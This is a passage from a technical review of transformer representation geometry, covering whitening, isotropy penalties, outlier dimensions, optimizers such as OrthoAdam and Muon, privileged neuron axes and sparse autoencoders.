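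A linear classifier with weights $w$ on the whitened vector makes exactly the same decisions as one on the original vector $x$ with weights $\Sigma^{-1/2}w$ and a suitable constant. Whitening may make the classifier easier to train, but it can't make classes linearly separable if they weren't already. This fits a 2020 result that Rudman and Eickhoff describe, in which a modified form of whitening between BERT and its classifier improved scores only minimally.

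Whitening can seriously harm clustering, which has no trained weights to compensate for the rescaling. Suppose a set of sentences is split evenly between two topics, whose averages are 10 apart along one of 768 directions and equal along the rest. Within each topic, the vectors have variance 1 in every direction. The squared distance between two sentences averages 1,536 if they share a topic and 1,636 if they don't, a difference of 6.5%. The total variance along the topic direction is 26, because it includes the gap between the topics. Whitening divides squared distances along that direction by 26, which reduces the difference to about 0.25%, and deleting the top component, which here is the topic direction, would remove the difference entirely.

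Evening out variance across directions helps when the directions with the most variance encode something irrelevant to the task, such as word frequency, and hurts when they encode a distinction the task depends on.

### Penalizing an offset or uneven variance during training

A penalty in the training loss changes the activations that the model itself uses. Gao and colleagues, who proposed the rare-word explanation of anisotropy, also proposed a penalty on average cosine similarity, now known as CosReg. Rudman and Eickhoff compared it with their own penalty, I-STAR, which acts on variance:

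$$L_{\text{I-STAR}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\big(1-\text{IsoScore}^{\star}(\tilde{X}, \zeta, \Sigma_S)\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary task loss, and $\tilde{X}$ is the set of token activations pooled from every layer. The loss favors isotropy when $\lambda$ is positive and anisotropy when it is negative.

IsoScore* is IsoScore computed from a more reliable covariance matrix. Ordinary IsoScore comes out too low on small samples, and a training batch may contain fewer tokens than an activation has coordinates, so the penalty would respond to an accident of sampling. Rudman and Eickhoff fix this by mixing the batch's covariance $\Sigma_X$ with a second estimate $\Sigma_S$ from a much larger sample:

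$$\Sigma_\zeta = (1-\zeta)\,\Sigma_X + \zeta\,\Sigma_S$$

This is the version in their algorithm, but their text swaps the two weights. They compute $\Sigma_S$ from 250,000 tokens before training and update it after every epoch (a full pass through the training data). Without this correction, performance dropped by up to 6%.

They fine-tuned BERT and two smaller relatives, ALBERT and DistilBERT, on nine tasks, including sentiment, grammar, paraphrase and question answering. They tried values of $\lambda$ from −5 to 5 and averaged results over five random seeds. Performance tended to fall as isotropy rose. With a negative $\lambda$, the models beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task.

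Most of these gains were below one point, and the largest was 1.2. Rudman and Eickhoff also tuned $\lambda$ and $\zeta$, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't have, so some of the improvement may come from the extra tuning. The trend across values of $\lambda$ is better evidence, although ALBERT showed no clear trend on two tasks.

CosReg lowered the score in 20 of the 27 combinations, in one case by more than five points. It moved the mean of the activations, mostly along one coordinate, but did little to even out the variance. After fine-tuning with CosReg on a sentiment task, the last layers of the three models still had IsoScores between 0.004 and 0.007. So making activations more isotropic usually hurt these models, whether the penalty reduced the mean's offset or evened out the variance.

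But fine-tuning is a hard test for isotropy. The pretrained weights have already adapted to an offset and uneven variance, and brief fine-tuning may not change that. Many of the tasks also have only two or three answers, which a model can separate along one or two directions. Rudman and Eickhoff acknowledge that their results don't show whether isotropy would harm a model that had it throughout pretraining.

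Diehl Martinez and colleagues did change pretraining, with a method that targets the rare-word cause of the offset. Normally, the correct token has a target probability of 1 and every other token has 0. Syntactic smoothing gives the correct token a target of $1-\alpha$ and divides the remaining $\alpha$ among the others, with larger shares for tokens that occur as similar parts of speech. If $t_i$ is the target for token $i$, the gradient step for its vector becomes

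$$\Delta e_i = \eta\,(t_i - p_i)\,h .$$

When the correct word is a verb, a rare verb's target probability can be higher than the probability $p_i$ that the model predicts for it. Training then moves the rare verb's vector towards the activation $h$ instead of away from it.

The experiment used a small 8-layer RoBERTa model trained on about 10 million words. In the version that reduced cosine similarity most, $\alpha$ started at 0.8 and fell to zero during training, which lowered the average cosine similarity from 0.51 to 0.31. The model's score on a grammar test rose from 71.4 to 72.2, while its scores on four fine-tuning tasks changed by between −1.9 and +0.8 points.

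Dividing $\alpha$ equally among all other tokens, regardless of part of speech, lowered the average cosine to 0.40, so about half of the reduction didn't depend on syntax. The experiment shows that a small model can have a smaller offset with almost no loss in performance, but average cosine doesn't measure whether the model's variance became more even.

### Keeping outlier dimensions from forming

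The simplest way to remove outlier dimensions is to rotate a finished model, which spreads the large values over all coordinates without changing the predictions. Engineers do this before quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. If those values must cover a range up to 1,000, ordinary entries near 1 all round to the same value.

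To prevent outlier dimensions during training, an optimizer must not favour the model's native axes as Adam does. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, keep Adam's formula but apply it in rotated axes. They call the result OrthoAdam:

```
g  = gradient of the weights
g' = Q · g                        (rotate the gradient)
s' = Adam's step computed from g'
s  = Qᵀ · s'                      (rotate the step back)
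weights = weights − learning rate · s
```

The rotation $Q$ is random, stays fixed during training, and differs for each set of weights. Adam still favours some axes, but they are no longer the same in different parts of the model. Elhage and colleagues achieved much the same effect with independent rotations inside the model, whereas OrthoAdam does not change the model's structure.

Kaul and colleagues also changed the softmax in attention so that a head can attend to nothing:

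$$\text{softmax-1}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The extra 1 acts like an additional token whose attention score and value vector are both zero. Su and colleagues list modified softmax functions, gates and learned attention biases among the main remedies for attention sinks.

Kaul and colleagues tested both changes in a GPT-2-style model with 130 million parameters. The figures for kurtosis and largest value are averages over layers.

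| Training method | Perplexity | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Largest value, first token | Largest value, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, ordinary softmax | 22.9 | 515 | 142 | 7,018 | 1,015 |
| Adam, softmax-1 | 22.7 | 175 | 144 | 1,134 | 968 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax | 23.1 | 446 | 20 | 4,285 | 433 |
| OrthoAdam, softmax-1 | 22.8 | 10 | 7 | 318 | 262 |

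Softmax-1 removed most of the extra size at the first token, where massive activations appear, but had almost no effect at other tokens. OrthoAdam did nearly the reverse. This suggests that massive activations and outlier dimensions have largely separate causes. The causes don't seem entirely separate, though. In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone left kurtosis at the other tokens at about 170, while both changes together reduced it to 6.9.

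OrthoAdam also needs a normalization step that treats all coordinates alike. In shorter runs with OrthoAdam and softmax-1, kurtosis was 3.0 when RMSNorm had a single gain for the whole vector, and 381 when it had a separate gain for each coordinate. With Adam instead of OrthoAdam, kurtosis was 140 even with a single gain.

In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the full method lowered kurtosis at ordinary tokens from 352 to 3.0, the value for a Gaussian, and perplexity went from 13.4 to 13.3. The largest entry still averaged 132. In a Gaussian vector with a few thousand entries, the largest is about 3.5 times the typical size, so typical entries were probably around 40 and the vectors were still long. The method slowed training by 20% at 130 million parameters and by 9% at 350 million.

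Muon, another optimizer without preferred axes, has spread mainly because it trains models faster. It treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a sum of patterns,

$$G = \sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},$$

where the $u_i$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $v_i$. The singular value $s_i$ is the strength of each pattern. Muon first averages the gradient over recent steps, then sets every nonzero strength to 1:

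$$\sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top} \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

If three patterns have strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1, gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far along the first as along the third, while Muon moves them equally far along all three. Rotating the axes changes each $u_i$ to $Qu_i$ but doesn't change the strengths, so the step rotates too. Finding the patterns exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the step with a few rounds of matrix multiplication.

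Muon usually trains only the matrices inside the layers, while Adam still trains the embeddings and the output table. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) keeps this division. It also uses an RMSNorm with a single gain and adds a learned matrix after the embedding table and another before the output table. These matrices can spread any outliers from the Adam-trained tables over many coordinates. After training, engineers can merge the matrices into the tables, so the finished model has no extra parts.

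Park and colleagues tested combinations of these changes in Llama-style models with 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The scores below are averages over ten benchmarks.

| Training recipe | Excess kurtosis | Score at full precision | Score at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 | 41.5 | 29.0 |
| Muon for every matrix, including the embeddings | 361.35 | 41.0 | 26.3 |
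| Full recipe | 0.04 | 41.4 | 37.5 |

Replacing Adam with Muon in the usual way barely reduced the outliers. Adding only one of the other two changes lowered excess kurtosis to 67 or 703, depending on the change. The full recipe removed the outliers and left performance at full precision almost unchanged.

They then trained a model with the full recipe on 1 trillion tokens. Kurtosis stayed near zero throughout, and training took only 2% longer than with Adam. At 4 bits, the model scored 35.7, compared with 26.5 for an Adam-trained model of the same size and training length. The Adam model scored close to chance on many of the multiple-choice tests.

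This is the best evidence so far that a language model doesn't need outlier dimensions. The run was also long enough to address the worry that outliers might just appear later. However, Park and colleagues tested only one model size, and excess kurtosis near zero doesn't rule out a large offset or uneven variance. The model also still had attention sinks, although it had no massive activations.

Rotating a model provides much of the practical benefit without retraining. Plain 4-bit rounding raised the Adam model's perplexity to 14,476, but rotating the model first with a method called QuaRot kept it to 16.6. The outlier-free model had a perplexity of 45.9 with plain rounding and 14.4 with QuaRot.

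Switching to Muon only for fine-tuning has little effect on activation kurtosis. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares models fine-tuned with Muon and with Adam on eight benchmarks. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four of them, slightly higher on two and about the same on two. One would expect this if the outliers were already built into the pretrained weights.

*S2D* (2026) proposes a method that counteracts the growth of the largest singular values in the weights. It argues that the corresponding directions carry meaning, but that the extreme sizes of the values are mostly artifacts of the optimizer. The long training run by Park and colleagues supports the view that outliers are preventable. But the deletion experiments showed that a model trained with outliers may still depend on them.

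### Penalizing large values directly

Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *TWEO*, leave both the optimizer and the architecture alone. They add a penalty on the size of the activations that come out of each of the $n$ layers:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{|A^{(l)}|}{\tau}\right)^{4}\right]$$

The expectation averages over all entries of the activations $A^{(l)}$, and most experiments use $\tau = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. Before averaging, an entry of 1.5 contributes 0.06, an entry of 3 contributes 1, and an entry of 30 contributes 10,000. The fourth power therefore penalizes extreme values heavily while leaving ordinary values almost unconstrained.

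This penalty depends on the axes. An offset of length 30 contributes 10,000 if it lies on a single coordinate, but only 13 in total if it is spread evenly over 768 coordinates. TWEO therefore puts strong pressure on a model to spread an offset out, but little pressure to remove it.

In a GPT-2 model with 1.6 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the largest activation during training from 32,889 to 19. Perplexity fell from 13.8 to 12.4 in that model, and from 20.0 to 18.7 in the smallest model, which has 124 million parameters. These gains are much larger than those from the other methods, but instability in the runs without the penalty may explain some of them. At two intermediate sizes, training collapsed without the penalty, so those comparisons are weak evidence of how the penalty affects a model that trains stably.

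The TWEO penalty also made training with 8-bit numbers possible. At 1.6 billion parameters, ordinary 8-bit training reached a perplexity of 93, far worse than the 12.6 reached with TWEO. The supplement to *TWEO* (2026) reports that the penalty lengthens training by 1% to 2% for models of 1.6 to 7 billion parameters. Switching to 8-bit numbers then saves 17% to 27% of the original time.

These results are surprising because Qiu and colleagues found that capping activations at 100 made training fail in an ordinary model. The difference may arise because a cap blocks the gradient for any value beyond it, whereas a penalty keeps pushing the value down while the model learns another way to perform the same function. The two experiments used different architectures, so this explanation is only a guess.

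Liang and colleagues argue that extreme activation values come from the structure of the trained weights, not the text. They found that the largest activation in Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged 1,690 on real text and 1,622 on random tokens. This similarity rules out the text's meaning as the cause, but not a token's position, because a random sequence also has a first token.

### How Muon changes what a model learns

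Two models can predict equally well and still represent different features, so changing a model's optimizer could affect interpretability even if it doesn't make its predictions worse. Most of the research on this is about the Muon optimizer.

*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a weight matrix as a store of facts, each linking an input direction to an output direction. If one fact appears 100 times as often as another, its pattern in the gradient is roughly 100 times as strong. Muon gives both patterns a strength of 1, so the model should learn the two facts at about the same rate.

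In one experiment, models with 160 million parameters were trained to answer questions about more than 200,000 synthetic biographies. A few people appeared very often and most appeared rarely. Models trained with either Adam or Muon learned the frequent people almost perfectly, but those trained with Muon learned the rare ones faster and more evenly.

In a separate experiment on web text, Muon also produced weight matrices with more even singular values than Adam did. After 10,000 steps, the loss was 3.92 with Adam and 3.57 with Muon. Using Muon only for the MLP layers and the attention matrices that carry content between tokens gave a loss of 3.59, so nearly all of the benefit came from using it there.

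More even weights don't necessarily mean more isotropic activations. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, measured the activations of GPT-2-style models with 124 million parameters. They used the effective rank,

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i\log q_i\Big),$$

where $q_i$ is the share of the total squared size that lies along the $i$th principal direction. It averaged 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam, in a space of 768 dimensions. The ten strongest directions still held 83% of the total with Muon, compared with 86% with Adam. Since the calculation doesn't centre the activations, a smaller offset could explain the difference as well as more even variance could. Muon's updates are almost perfectly isotropic, but the activations of the resulting model are nearly as anisotropic as before.

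The Muon models predicted text with typing errors better than the Adam models did, and reached lower perplexity after fine-tuning on three sets of instructions. The same was true at 354 million parameters. These results suggest that the Muon models' features are more robust and easier to reuse, but Muon models also tend to be better trained after the same number of steps, which could produce similar gains.

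Learning every pattern at the same rate may also have a drawback. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) note that gradient descent tends to learn the strongest patterns first and add weaker ones later. This order can help if the strongest pattern is the one that generalizes. They trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and added to each image a single pixel whose position revealed the correct digit. The pixel is called a spurious feature because it predicts the digit in the training data but not elsewhere.

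Muon began relying on the pixel earlier than SGD. When the pixel was faint, SGD was more accurate on images without it, because the digit was the stronger pattern. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned it before the digit, and Muon was more accurate. Which optimizer works better when the data contains a spurious feature therefore depends on how strong that feature is.

In another experiment, a small linear network was trained on the same simple task for seven input sources and seven output sources, but saw only 14 of the 49 possible pairings. With SGD, the network learned a shared representation that also worked for the other pairings. When trained with a simplified version of Muon, it memorized the pairings it had seen and failed on most others. Its hidden layer then used many more than the four dimensions the task required.

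These are toy tasks, and most of the comparisons are with SGD, which researchers rarely use to train language models, so we can't conclude that Muon does worse than Adam in practice. But the results show that a network can use extra dimensions to store separate copies of something it could have represented once, so using more dimensions isn't always a sign of better features.

Some of the best-known open-weight models now use Muon, including DeepSeek-V4 (Dragutinović and colleagues) and GLM-5 (Ruan and colleagues), but they may still have outlier dimensions. Park and colleagues trained a model with Muon in the usual way, with Adam for the embeddings and a separate gain for each coordinate, and its excess kurtosis was still 1,575. Any large model trained this way will probably have outlier dimensions too.

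## What single neurons and coordinates reveal, and what is lost when the axes are evened out

Interpretability researchers would lose nothing by evening out a model's axes if those axes were no more useful than randomly rotated ones. Whether they are more useful depends on the part of the model. The nonlinearity fixes the axes of MLP neurons, whereas any special status of the residual stream's coordinates comes mostly from training. An optimizer without preferred axes, such as Muon, should therefore affect the two very differently.

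### How the nonlinearity fixes the neuron axes

In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested how much the neuron axes matter in an image classifier with 92% accuracy. They applied a random rotation just before the nonlinearity in one layer, froze that layer, and retrained the later ones. The later layers could not undo the rotation, as they could have in a network without nonlinearities, and the error rose significantly. Rotating and freezing several layers in turn hurt performance about as much as leaving those layers with random weights.

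It is also possible to move the special axes on purpose. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) uses a nonlinear function built around a chosen set of directions $b_i$:

$$\sigma(x) = \sum_i \tanh\big(\max(0,\; x\cdot b_i)\big)\, b_i$$

If the $b_i$ lie along the coordinate axes, this function acts on each neuron separately, as usual. Rotating the $b_i$ changes which directions the function treats specially. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) found that the network's representations tended to align with these directions, and that the alignment moved when the directions did. This is good evidence that the nonlinearity causes the alignment, but it doesn't show that each axis represents a single clear feature.

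### Tracing a behaviour through neurons

A circuit is a small set of a model's internal units that accounts for one behaviour. To find circuits for subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues used pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent". They measured the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one, written $m$ below. To test a candidate circuit $C$, they left its units alone and set all the others to their average values:

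$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit reproduces the behaviour by itself. They also ran the reverse test, disabling the circuit and keeping everything else. If the circuit is complete, the behaviour should disappear.

There are too many possible circuits to test each one, so the researchers estimated each unit's contribution and kept the highest-ranked units. A standard method, which averages gradients at several points between the two inputs, made neuron circuits look somewhat larger than circuits of SAE entries. The difference disappeared when they switched to RelP, which treats attention weights and normalization factors as constants for a given input.

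The hundredfold advantage of neurons over the MLP's output coordinates is the result most relevant to the choice of axes. The output is the neuron activations multiplied by a matrix, so it contains no information that the neurons lack. Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons do better because the nonlinearity gives them a privileged basis. This is probably right, but the comparison changes the number of axes as well as their direction, since Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons per layer and only 4,096 output coordinates. Comparing the neurons with a random rotation of their activations would be a cleaner test.

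Neuron circuits also worked on the task of naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, which requires a hidden intermediate step of identifying the state. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from the city to the state, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons.

The neurons in a small circuit can still be hard to interpret, because a neuron that matters for verb agreement can also respond to something unrelated in other texts.

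### Why separately trained networks might share neurons

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give a mathematical argument for why the same neurons might appear in different networks. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map, plus a constant, turns the activations of one into those of the other, and strongly aligned if individual neurons match, apart from their scale. Weakly aligned layers can normally differ by any rotation, but their theorem rules this out if the networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers and the task makes real use of the neurons in between.

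The proof for ReLU depends on the function's bend at zero. Suppose the neurons in one network receive $z_1$ and $z_2$, while those in another receive $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The two sets of inputs are linearly related, but after ReLU, the first network's outputs bend where $z_1$ or $z_2$ is zero, and the second network's outputs bend along the two diagonals. No linear map can move a bend from one line to another, so the next layers cannot be linearly related if they use these neurons. Therefore, if the next layers are linearly related, the neurons in the two networks must match.

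How many neurons must match depends on how hard the task is:

$$\text{share of neurons that match} \;\ge\; \frac{m_\ell(\varepsilon)}{d_\ell}$$

The numerator is the smallest number of neurons in layer $\ell$ that a network of this design can use to reach a loss of $\varepsilon$, and $d_\ell$ is the total number of neurons in the layer. If a task needs 3,000 of 4,000 neurons, the theorem guarantees that at least 75% match, but only 10% if the task needs 400. Yamins and Nayebi expect the ratio to be fairly high in language models, partly because larger models keep improving. However, that improvement shows only that extra neurons are useful, and many different sets of neurons might be equally useful.

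They also prove that agreement at the last layer extends to the earlier layers if no layer has redundant neurons, a condition real networks may not meet. Brown and colleagues trained image classifiers from different random starting points and matched their neurons as closely as they could. Wider networks did not match better. Except in the narrowest networks, trained networks matched each other less well than untrained ones did.

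So the neuron axes can be special in every network yet differ between networks. To read neurons, researchers only need the axes to be special in the model they are studying. If models also shared their neurons, researchers could reuse one model's labels in another.

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that in transformers the theorem applies to MLP neurons and, in a modified form, to attention heads. It does not apply to residual stream coordinates.

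### Networks without neuron axes

Removing the nonlinearity from an MLP removes its neuron axes completely. What remains is two matrices in a row, and for any invertible matrix $A$,

$$W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}\,x = \big(W_{\text{out}}A^{-1}\big)\big(A\,W_{\text{in}}\big)\,x .$$

Without a nonlinearity in the MLP, the hidden values can be rotated, stretched or mixed without changing the output. In *AERO*, Jha and Reagen (2024) trained small GPT-2 models of this kind on computer code, because nonlinear functions take a lot of computation on encrypted data. Removing only the MLP nonlinearity raised perplexity by about 26%. In a version that also lacked LayerNorm, they merged the MLP's two matrices into one, which left no hidden neurons to read.

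A network can also keep a nonlinearity that has no preferred axes. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, proposes functions that change only a vector's length:

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(\lVert x\rVert\big)\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f(Rx) = R\,f(x)\ \text{ for any rotation } R .$$

With ReLU, rotating the vector $(1,-1)$ before applying the function gave a different result from rotating it afterwards. With Bird's function and $\sigma = \tanh$, the vector becomes $(0.63, -0.63)$, and a 45-degree rotation turns that into $(0.89, 0)$. Rotating first gives $(1.41, 0)$, and applying the function then gives the same $(0.89, 0)$. Since the order makes no difference, the neighbouring weights can absorb any rotation, and no set of neurons is more natural than another.

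Bird uses this freedom to choose convenient axes. Any weight matrix can be written as $W = R\Lambda Q^{\top}$, where $R$ and $Q$ are rotations, possibly with a reflection, and $\Lambda$ is diagonal. The neighbouring layers can absorb $R$ and $Q$, so each neuron connects to only one neuron in the next layer, and the weakest connections are easy to find and remove. Bird also suggests choosing axes that make the activations as statistically independent as possible, which might make them easier to interpret. So a network without native neuron axes could still have readable ones, but researchers would have to look for them. Bird develops the method for simple feed-forward networks, not language models.

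A network with a rotation-symmetric function may also be able to store fewer features, although this is an inference from the formula and not a measured result. Bird's function multiplies every entry of the vector by the same number, so it can't set a small error in one feature to zero while keeping another feature. ReLU can, and networks that store more features than they have dimensions rely on this.

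### A slight preference in the residual stream

The slight preference for native axes that de Varda and colleagues found in the residual stream extends beyond matches between models. They also used brain responses and linguistic properties as targets, and they gradually rotated the axes from their native orientation towards a random one. Their 12 models have between 124 million and 3 billion parameters and come from six families: GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen3, Pythia and Mamba, which is not a transformer.

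Between models, the average correlation fell steadily from 0.27 to 0.25 as the axes were rotated. Squaring these correlations suggests that a native coordinate accounts for roughly 7% of the variance in its match, and a randomly rotated one for roughly 6%. Two copies of Pythia-160M trained from different random starting points had a higher correlation, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by a similar amount.

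Another set of targets came from brain scans of people reading the same 627 sentences. After a random rotation, the average correlation between a small brain region and its best-matching coordinate fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. Every model showed a decrease in both. The correlations are low partly because the scans are noisy. Even in the most reliable regions, a person's responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at only 0.09 to 0.13.

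The last targets were linguistic properties. Some were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and others were human ratings of words.

| Property | Native correlation minus rotated | Models where native axes did better | Correlation with the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammar, 12 tests | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
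| Category membership, such as caterpillars and insects | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.58 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The last column uses one rotation per model layer for all the properties at once. De Varda and colleagues conclude that the native axes are "partially canonical", meaning better than random but far from the best possible. The best rotation can score well easily, though, because it only has to point one coordinate along the direction that best predicts each property, which is much the same as training a linear classifier. The table covers 23 separate labels and ratings, and each model has at least 768 coordinates, so there is plenty of room to give each label or rating its own axis. The high scores show that the properties lie along directions, but not that the model has a second, better set of axes.

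The native axes also allowed sparser readouts. De Varda and colleagues trained linear readouts to predict each property from all the coordinates, then measured the kurtosis of the weights. It was higher in native axes than in rotated ones in every model, so fewer coordinates held most of the weight. They suggest that this could reduce interference between features, but did not test it. Because the researchers trained these readouts, the result doesn't show that the model's own layers read from only a few coordinates.

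Massive activations do not explain the preference for native axes, because de Varda and colleagues excluded the first token and any final punctuation mark or special token. The activation vectors of these tokens were often orders of magnitude longer than the rest, and including them inflated the results.

Outlier dimensions could still contribute. A random rotation mixes a high-variance coordinate into all the others, where it can obscure weaker signals. Scaling every coordinate to the same variance prevents this only if the scaling comes before the rotation. De Varda and colleagues scaled the coordinates, but their description leaves the order unclear.

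A strong shared direction can also distort the comparison. When they matched only positive correlations instead of allowing either sign, the result for one brain experiment became marginal. They traced this to GPT-2 XL, where all the coordinates in late layers vary together along one direction.

In the five sizes of Pythia, the advantage of native axes over random ones grew during training, reaching an average of 0.014 by the end. It grew even though, in the four larger sizes, the overall match between the coordinates of separately trained copies peaked within the first 2,000 steps, then fell and only partly recovered.

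De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam causes the preference through the MLP's output weights. Adam scales each of these weights separately, which could lead a coordinate to receive most of its input from a few neurons and so respond to the same things they do. If separately trained models have similar neurons, they would then also have similar coordinates. Nobody has checked whether the best-matched coordinates are the ones that depend on a few neurons.

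### Do separately trained models differ by a random rotation?

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* found that copies of Pythia-70m differ by a purely random rotation, which seems to rule out such a preference. De Varda and colleagues also included a Pythia model of the same size, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement.

The paper fits the rotation $R$ that best turns one copy's activations into another's. Without it, an SAE trained on one copy usually reconstructed the other's activations worse than if it had always guessed their average. With the rotation, it recovered 85% to 99% of the variance. The main evidence that $R$ is random is its distance from the identity matrix, which averaged 31.99. A random rotation of 512 coordinates gives

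$$\lVert R - I\rVert_F \approx \sqrt{2\cdot 512} = 32.00 .$$

But this test would give nearly the same result if the two copies had identical axes in a different order, and there is no reason to expect separately trained models to order their coordinates the same way. If the coordinates matched exactly except for a random change in order, $R$ would be a random reordering. On average, a random reordering leaves one coordinate in place, which makes the distance about $\sqrt{2\cdot 511} = 31.97$. The paper also shows that the eigenvalues of $R$ are spread around a circle, as they are for a random rotation. The eigenvalues of a random reordering are spread almost as evenly, so this test can't distinguish a reordering from a rotation either.

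The distance from $R$ to the closest reordering is more informative. It was 29.6, whereas it would be zero if every coordinate had an exact partner. This rules out fully shared axes, which de Varda and colleagues also reject, but not a slight preference. If the average entry of $R$ for matched coordinates rose by 0.014, the size of the preference in Pythia, the distance would fall by only about 0.2. By a rough calculation, chance alone gives a distance between 29.6 and 29.9, depending on the exact matching rule. The comparison with Pythia is only approximate because entries of $R$ are not correlations, but it shows that the two findings don't conflict.

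A rotation doesn't account for every difference between the copies. After rotation, an SAE entry's activity in one copy had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44 with its activity in another, depending on the layer. An SAE can therefore reconstruct another copy's activations well even though many of its entries respond to different tokens in that copy.

In the same paper, SAEs trained separately on different copies had decoder directions that matched with an average cosine above 0.9. This is puzzling because, if the copies differ by a random rotation, the closest matches among about 4,000 directions should have a cosine below 0.2. The SAEs may have started from the same random directions and moved little during training, in which case the high cosine is not evidence of shared features.

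Coordinates are more stable within a single training run than between separate copies. The rotation that best aligned step 3,000 of one Pythia run with step 143,000 was 16.8 from the identity, about half the distance found between copies. The average overlap between a coordinate and its earlier self was therefore about 0.72, so a label from early in training may still partly apply at the end. The paper measured this at only one layer and for one pair of checkpoints.

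### Directions set by the prediction

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) proposes a different kind of privileged direction, the output vector of the token the model is about to predict. This direction therefore changes from one token to the next and needn't lie along any coordinate.

Guda studied 18 models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. The method removes the prediction direction from each activation, then sorts the remaining directions into three groups, from most to least variable between prompts. Scrambling the most variable group changed the generated text immediately, while scrambling the second group changed it several tokens later.

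The names of the groups can mislead, because Guda calls the high-variance directions "prediction-proximal" even though the method makes them exactly perpendicular to the prediction direction. They are close to the prediction only in the order of the calculation. Removing one direction out of thousands barely changes which of the others vary most, so these groups should resemble ordinary principal components, although Guda reports that some geometric patterns are stronger in the groups.

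Guda also found that the prediction direction is nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variation, at an average of 84 to 87 degrees, and suggests that this separation serves to protect the prediction from interference. But in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction would also be about 87 degrees from any fixed set of ten axes. The prediction direction is, if anything, slightly closer to those main axes than expected by chance.

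The most variable group had an effective dimension of only about 4 on short factual questions, regardless of the model's width. Those 224 prompts were just 14 questions, each worded 16 ways, so they could not have varied along many directions. On open-ended prompts, the effective dimension rose to about 14. Guda accepts that it depends on the prompts.

The prediction direction matters because the model computes the predicted token's score as a dot product with it. Its importance therefore doesn't depend on the coordinate axes, and evening them out would not remove it.

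### What an optimizer without preferred axes would erase

In the residual stream, such an optimizer should leave the coordinates with no special status. If the initial weights, the normalization and the optimizer all treat rotated axes alike, then by symmetry training was equally likely to produce any rotated version of the finished model, so the native axes are no different from a random set. Training the embeddings with Adam, or giving each coordinate its own normalization gain, would break this symmetry.

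Researchers have measured only part of this effect. Heavy tails nearly disappeared in the models that Elhage and colleagues trained with independent rotations and in those that Park and colleagues trained with their full Muon recipe. De Varda and colleagues did not compare optimizers, so we can only predict that their correlation between models would fall from 0.27 to about 0.25 and that readouts would become as dense as they are in rotated axes.

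For most features, evening out the axes would lose little, because single coordinates were poor detectors to begin with. The loss would be larger for the few outlier dimensions that carry useful information, such as the GPT-2 coordinate that, after fine-tuning, could classify film reviews almost as well as the whole model. Without preferred axes, the same information would probably lie along a direction that mixes many coordinates. A linear classifier could still find it, but someone reading one coordinate at a time would miss it.

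MLP neurons should remain privileged directions under any optimizer, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron individually, though this too is an inference. Adam also scales each neuron's weights separately, which may encourage features to settle on single neurons. Muon would remove that influence, so neurons in a Muon-trained model could still be privileged but each mix more features. Researchers could test this by training two models that differ only in their optimizer and comparing how many neurons each needs for the same behaviour.

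## How sparse autoencoders behave on off-centre and uneven activations

Rotating the activations leaves the best sparse autoencoder (SAE) essentially unchanged, because its weights can rotate to match. For a rotation $Q$, the changes are:

$$x' = Qx,\qquad W_{\text{enc}}' = W_{\text{enc}}Q^{\top},\qquad W_{\text{dec}}' = QW_{\text{dec}},\qquad b_{\text{dec}}' = Qb_{\text{dec}}$$

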